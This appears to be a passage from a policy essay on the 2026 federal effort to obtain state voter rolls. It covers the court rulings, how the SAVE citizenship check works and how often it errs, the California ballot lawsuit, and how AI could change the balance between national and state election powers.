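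Party rivalry explains only some of the refusals. Georgia, Utah and West Virginia all have Republican governments, but they refused and the department sued them. It also sued Kentucky, whose Republican secretary of state had declined to sign the department's data-sharing agreement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky (2026). The court dismissed that case in July.

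### The Michigan ruling

Michigan's case was the first of these to reach an appeals court. In *United States v. Benson*, decided on 24 June 2026, two of three Sixth Circuit judges ruled for the state. The department relied on the 1960 law that gives the attorney general access to voting records that "come into" an election officer's possession.

The majority held that Michigan's roll did not come into the secretary of state's possession, because her own office had created it. It compared her to a baker who buys flour and eggs. The ingredients come into the baker's possession, but it would be odd to say the same of the cake. The majority also noted that the 1960 law makes it a crime to alter the records it covers, while later laws require states to update their rolls constantly.

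The dissenting judge thought this missed the point of the law. The roll combines registration forms and other records that did come from outside, and he saw no reason why combining them should exempt them from the law. He also thought a state could update its current list while keeping the old forms.

The majority's second reason was that the law requires a demand to state both its basis and its purpose, and none of the department's three letters to Michigan did both. The department could fix that with a better letter, but the first reason would be harder to overcome. In August, the full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Benson* (2026) notes that Congress could amend the 1960 law to include voter rolls. That seems unlikely soon, given the Republicans' heavy losses in November.

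AI could weaken the effect of this ruling. The majority stressed that the department had asked for the finished list, not the papers behind it, such as the registration forms voters send in. Millions of forms would once have been almost useless to a national agency because someone would have had to read them, but AI could now do that and rebuild part of the roll. The result would be incomplete, since the law requires states to keep these records for only 22 months after an election, and the department would still have to give a proper reason for requesting the records.

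### How SAVE checks a voter

The department planned to run the rolls it obtained through SAVE. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how SAVE has changed. Congress created the system in 1986 so that benefit offices could check applicants' immigration status. For nearly four decades it mainly searched Homeland Security's records, and an office usually looked up one person at a time, using a number from the immigration authorities. It could not normally confirm that someone born in the United States was a citizen, because Homeland Security had no file on them.

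In 2025 Homeland Security connected SAVE to Social Security records and let users upload whole lists. A check now works like this:

1. An election office uploads voters' names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. Homeland Security sends them to the Social Security Administration.
3. That agency reports whether the number, the name and the date of birth each match its records, and whether those records show the person as a citizen, as foreign-born or as dead.
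4. Homeland Security passes the results to the election office. If SAVE cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, it may tell the office to contact the voter, who may then have to show proof.
5. The election office decides whether to remove the voter.

Simple checks take seconds, but those that need a person can take days. Most of this is ordinary database matching, which predates today's AI.

The main weakness is outdated information. Someone who got a Social Security number as a foreign student and later became a citizen may still appear in Social Security's records as a noncitizen, so the mistakes mostly affect naturalized citizens. Homeland Security has its own records of naturalizations, and better matching of the two agencies' records could prevent some errors, such as those caused by name changes.

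### How often the check is wrong

Nobody seems to have published a national error rate for the new version of SAVE. As in the food-aid example, even a low error rate could mean that most flags are mistakes, because so few registered voters are noncitizens. Suppose 1 in 10,000 registered voters is a noncitizen, and SAVE flags every noncitizen but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 citizens. Among 210 million registered voters, it would flag 21,000 noncitizens and about 210,000 citizens.

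If SAVE catches every noncitizen, the general rule is roughly:

Citizens flagged per noncitizen flagged = share of citizens wrongly flagged ÷ share of voters who are noncitizens

If SAVE wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 citizens, it would flag as many citizens as noncitizens. At 1 in 100,000, it would flag ten noncitizens for each citizen.

In October 2025 Texas announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 possible noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters, or about 1 in 6,600. Even if every flag had been wrong, the error rate would have been far below the 1 in 1,000 in the example.

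But some of the flags were wrong. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the roughly 100 people on the county's part of the list had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driver's licence office. If the same share applied across Texas, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 1 voter in 26,000, or one citizen for every three noncitizens. Travis County may not be typical, and a quarter is probably a minimum, since others on its list may have been citizens who had never shown that office proof.

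At the Texas rate, a national check would wrongly flag about 8,000 citizens. Whether they lose their vote depends on how their county follows up. A county that searches its own files and calls people can correct most mistakes. One that sends a single letter and removes everyone who does not answer will remove citizens who have moved or who threw the letter away. SAVE is useful for finding cases to investigate, but local staff still have to investigate them, as with the national lists of Medicaid members with unconfirmed immigration status.

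### What cooperating states agreed to

The Brennan Center counts at least 16 states that gave the Justice Department their complete voter rolls. *Trump is building a national voter registry, threatening state control of elections* (Knutson, 2026) reports that at least 18 states complied in some way. The article appeared in Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a lawyer who represents Democrats in election cases.

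The department wanted these states to sign an agreement giving them 45 days to remove voters it flagged. Alaska and Texas signed. South Carolina signed a version that let it confirm for itself that voters were ineligible before removing them. Mississippi, South Dakota and Tennessee handed over their rolls but refused to sign. So even some of the administration's allies would share data but would not give up the decision about who could vote.

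Internal messages from the summer of 2026 confirm that the Justice Department was also passing voter records to Homeland Security, which tried to use them for immigration enforcement with ELITE, Palantir's tool for finding people. A state that shared its roll to keep its elections accurate was therefore also supplying ICE with addresses.

### Two rulings on the national checks

In June 2026, Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, found the new version of SAVE unlawful, one of her two rulings against the administration (CBS News, *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*, 2026). An appeals court voted two to one against suspending her decision. But on 25 September the Supreme Court temporarily lifted the restrictions, so SAVE was available before the November election (PBS News, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped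 federal voter eligibility database*, 2026).

In her second ruling, on 9 October, Sooknanan struck down the Justice Department's whole policy of collecting voter rolls, sending them to Homeland Security for checking and pressing states to remove voters. Rivas (2026) explains in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*, also from Democracy Docket, that the decision covered files that states had handed over voluntarily. The department could no longer use them in the programme, although states could still run their own checks through SAVE. Sooknanan found that the policy had already caused US citizens to be removed from voter rolls and that the department had not properly considered this risk.

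The Justice Department appealed a week later and asked Judge Sooknanan to suspend the ruling, arguing that its letters were only requests that states could decline. She refused on 2 November in *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), writing that the letters used the word "demanding" and that the department had sued each state that did not comply. The department's own lawyers had described the letters as a way to "compel states to turn over statewide voter lists".

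Unlike a state's refusal, the ruling protects voters in states that agreed to share their data. But it has the same weakness as the Medicaid order, because it came after national agencies had received and used the data.

### California's 20,000 ballots

Four days after the October ruling, the Justice Department sent letters to California election officials, threatening legal action unless they reviewed a list of alleged noncitizens on Los Angeles's rolls within 48 hours (Herb, Sneed and Perez, 2026, *Trump administration escalates voter roll fight with threats against California election officials*). When the department then sued, California had already sent ballots to all 23 million of its registered voters. Voting-rights groups feared that the lawsuit broke Sooknanan's order, as News From The States reported in *Last-minute Trump DOJ suit in California* (2026).

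The department asked the court to make California set aside about 20,000 ballots, without discarding them, until someone could verify the voters' immigration status. It acted before the count because officials can no longer link a ballot to a voter once they process it, so they cannot remove an illegal vote.

The judge, David Carter, refused because he thought separating the ballots so late could deprive citizens of their votes and would "wreak havoc" on the election. He agreed with California officials that the list was out of date and included legitimate voters. An appeals court also refused the department's request, as did the Supreme Court on the evening before the election, as Gooding (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's demand to set aside California ballots*.

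Carter had also appointed a special master, an outside expert, to assess the list and find out whether California could have separated the ballots. That review would have been a rare independent test of a national list of suspected noncitizens, but it never happened. On 6 November, three days after the election and about a week before the hearing, the department asked to drop its case. The department said that California would have mixed the disputed ballots with the rest by the hearing, according to the Associated Press' *US Justice Department drops bid to force California to set aside* (2026).

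The list's size gives some reason to doubt its accuracy. It equaled about 1 in 1,150 of California's registered voters, nearly six times the rate at which SAVE flagged voters in Texas. If 1 in 10,000 registered Californians were a noncitizen, the state would have had 2,300 of them, and at least 17,700 people on the list would have been citizens. The true share of noncitizens could be higher, and the department still says that thousands of likely noncitizens voted. The arrests cannot show whether the list is accurate, because prosecutors had charged only a few people and need much more evidence than a database match.

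Timing helped California because the state held the ballots, and each day of legal argument brought them closer to being counted. Landau and colleagues valued state officials partly because these officials could delay an autocratic president, and even a short delay is valuable when an election has a fixed date. The fixed date also makes late errors harmful to voters, whereas a check in the spring would leave months for officials to write to people and for citizens to find their papers.

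### Who counted the votes

State and local officials counted the votes in 2026, as usual. In California, they had processed about 9 million ballots by the Friday after the election and had nearly 5 million left. No national agency is publicly known to have tried to count the votes itself or to have seized ballots from that election before certification. The California lawsuit came closest to national control of the count, but the department wanted a court to order state officials to act, and those officials would have kept the ballots.

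On 28 January 2026, the FBI used a search warrant to seize more than 600 boxes containing the 2020 ballots of over 500,000 voters from Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. A judge refused the county's request to return them, partly because the 2020 election was over and the seizure would not hinder future ones. That reasoning might not apply to a seizure during a count.

People connected with the first or second Trump administration also asked for access to voting equipment in Colorado and Missouri, and election officials in both states refused. Before the election, the Democratic National Committee sued for records of any plans to seize ballots or voting machines, as described in Democracy Docket's *Federal Election Interference Records Challenge II (DNC)*. The lawsuit shows the party was worried but is not evidence that such plans existed.

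The Justice Department sent monitors to several states' primaries in August and September 2026, including to polling stations in four Michigan cities, according to its *Nationwide Enforcement Actions*. Monitors watch how local officials run a polling station but have no power to run it themselves.

### What central AI could add at each step

AI would help a national executive most with registration and eligibility checks. It could read forms, link a person's records under different names and work out who has moved. In a second executive order, in March 2026, the president told national officials to compile a "State Citizenship List" for each state, and about two dozen states sued to block the order. Knutson fears the administration could use such a list to replace the states' rolls. Better AI would make the list more accurate, but a person's absence from it would not remove them from a state's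 roll unless a state official, a court or Congress gave it that effect.

AI could also follow up on flagged voters, which local staff now do. It could write to each person, read a photograph of a passport or naturalization certificate, and close the case in minutes. This would make mass checks much less harmful to citizens who answered, but it would not help someone who never saw the message or could not find the document. It would also make repeated checks easier.

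Issuing mail ballots mostly involves printing, mailing and tracking envelopes. Some counties already use software to compare signatures, and a central system could do the same if it had images of them. The national government already handles most mail ballots at some point through the US Postal Service, but it still depends on local offices to decide who gets a ballot and to accept returned ballots.

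Running polling stations would still take hundreds of thousands of people. AI adds little to vote counting, because ordinary scanners already read paper ballots quickly. A national agency that wanted to count the votes itself would need the paper ballots or good images of them, and local officials hold both. If the agency obtained the images, it could use software to produce a rival total within hours. That total would have no legal force, but a president could use it to cast doubt on the official total or to press a local board not to certify the results.

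The fight over the rolls is a good test of the argument that cheap labour would end states' leverage, because the labour was already cheap. SAVE could check voters in bulk, so *k*, the cost of acting alone in the bargaining model, was already low. But in a state that refused, *b* stayed close to zero because the national executive had no legal authority to remove voters from the roll. More capable software would have given it a better list, but not that authority.

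That protection depends on courts and on the officials themselves. A state government that agrees with the president can remove the voters that a national system flags, and AI would speed this up. The law makes local boards and state officials responsible for certifying results, but it cannot guarantee that they will do so honestly. If a board refused to certify a valid count, the remedy would usually be a state court order. Neither the refusal nor the order would require national computing power.
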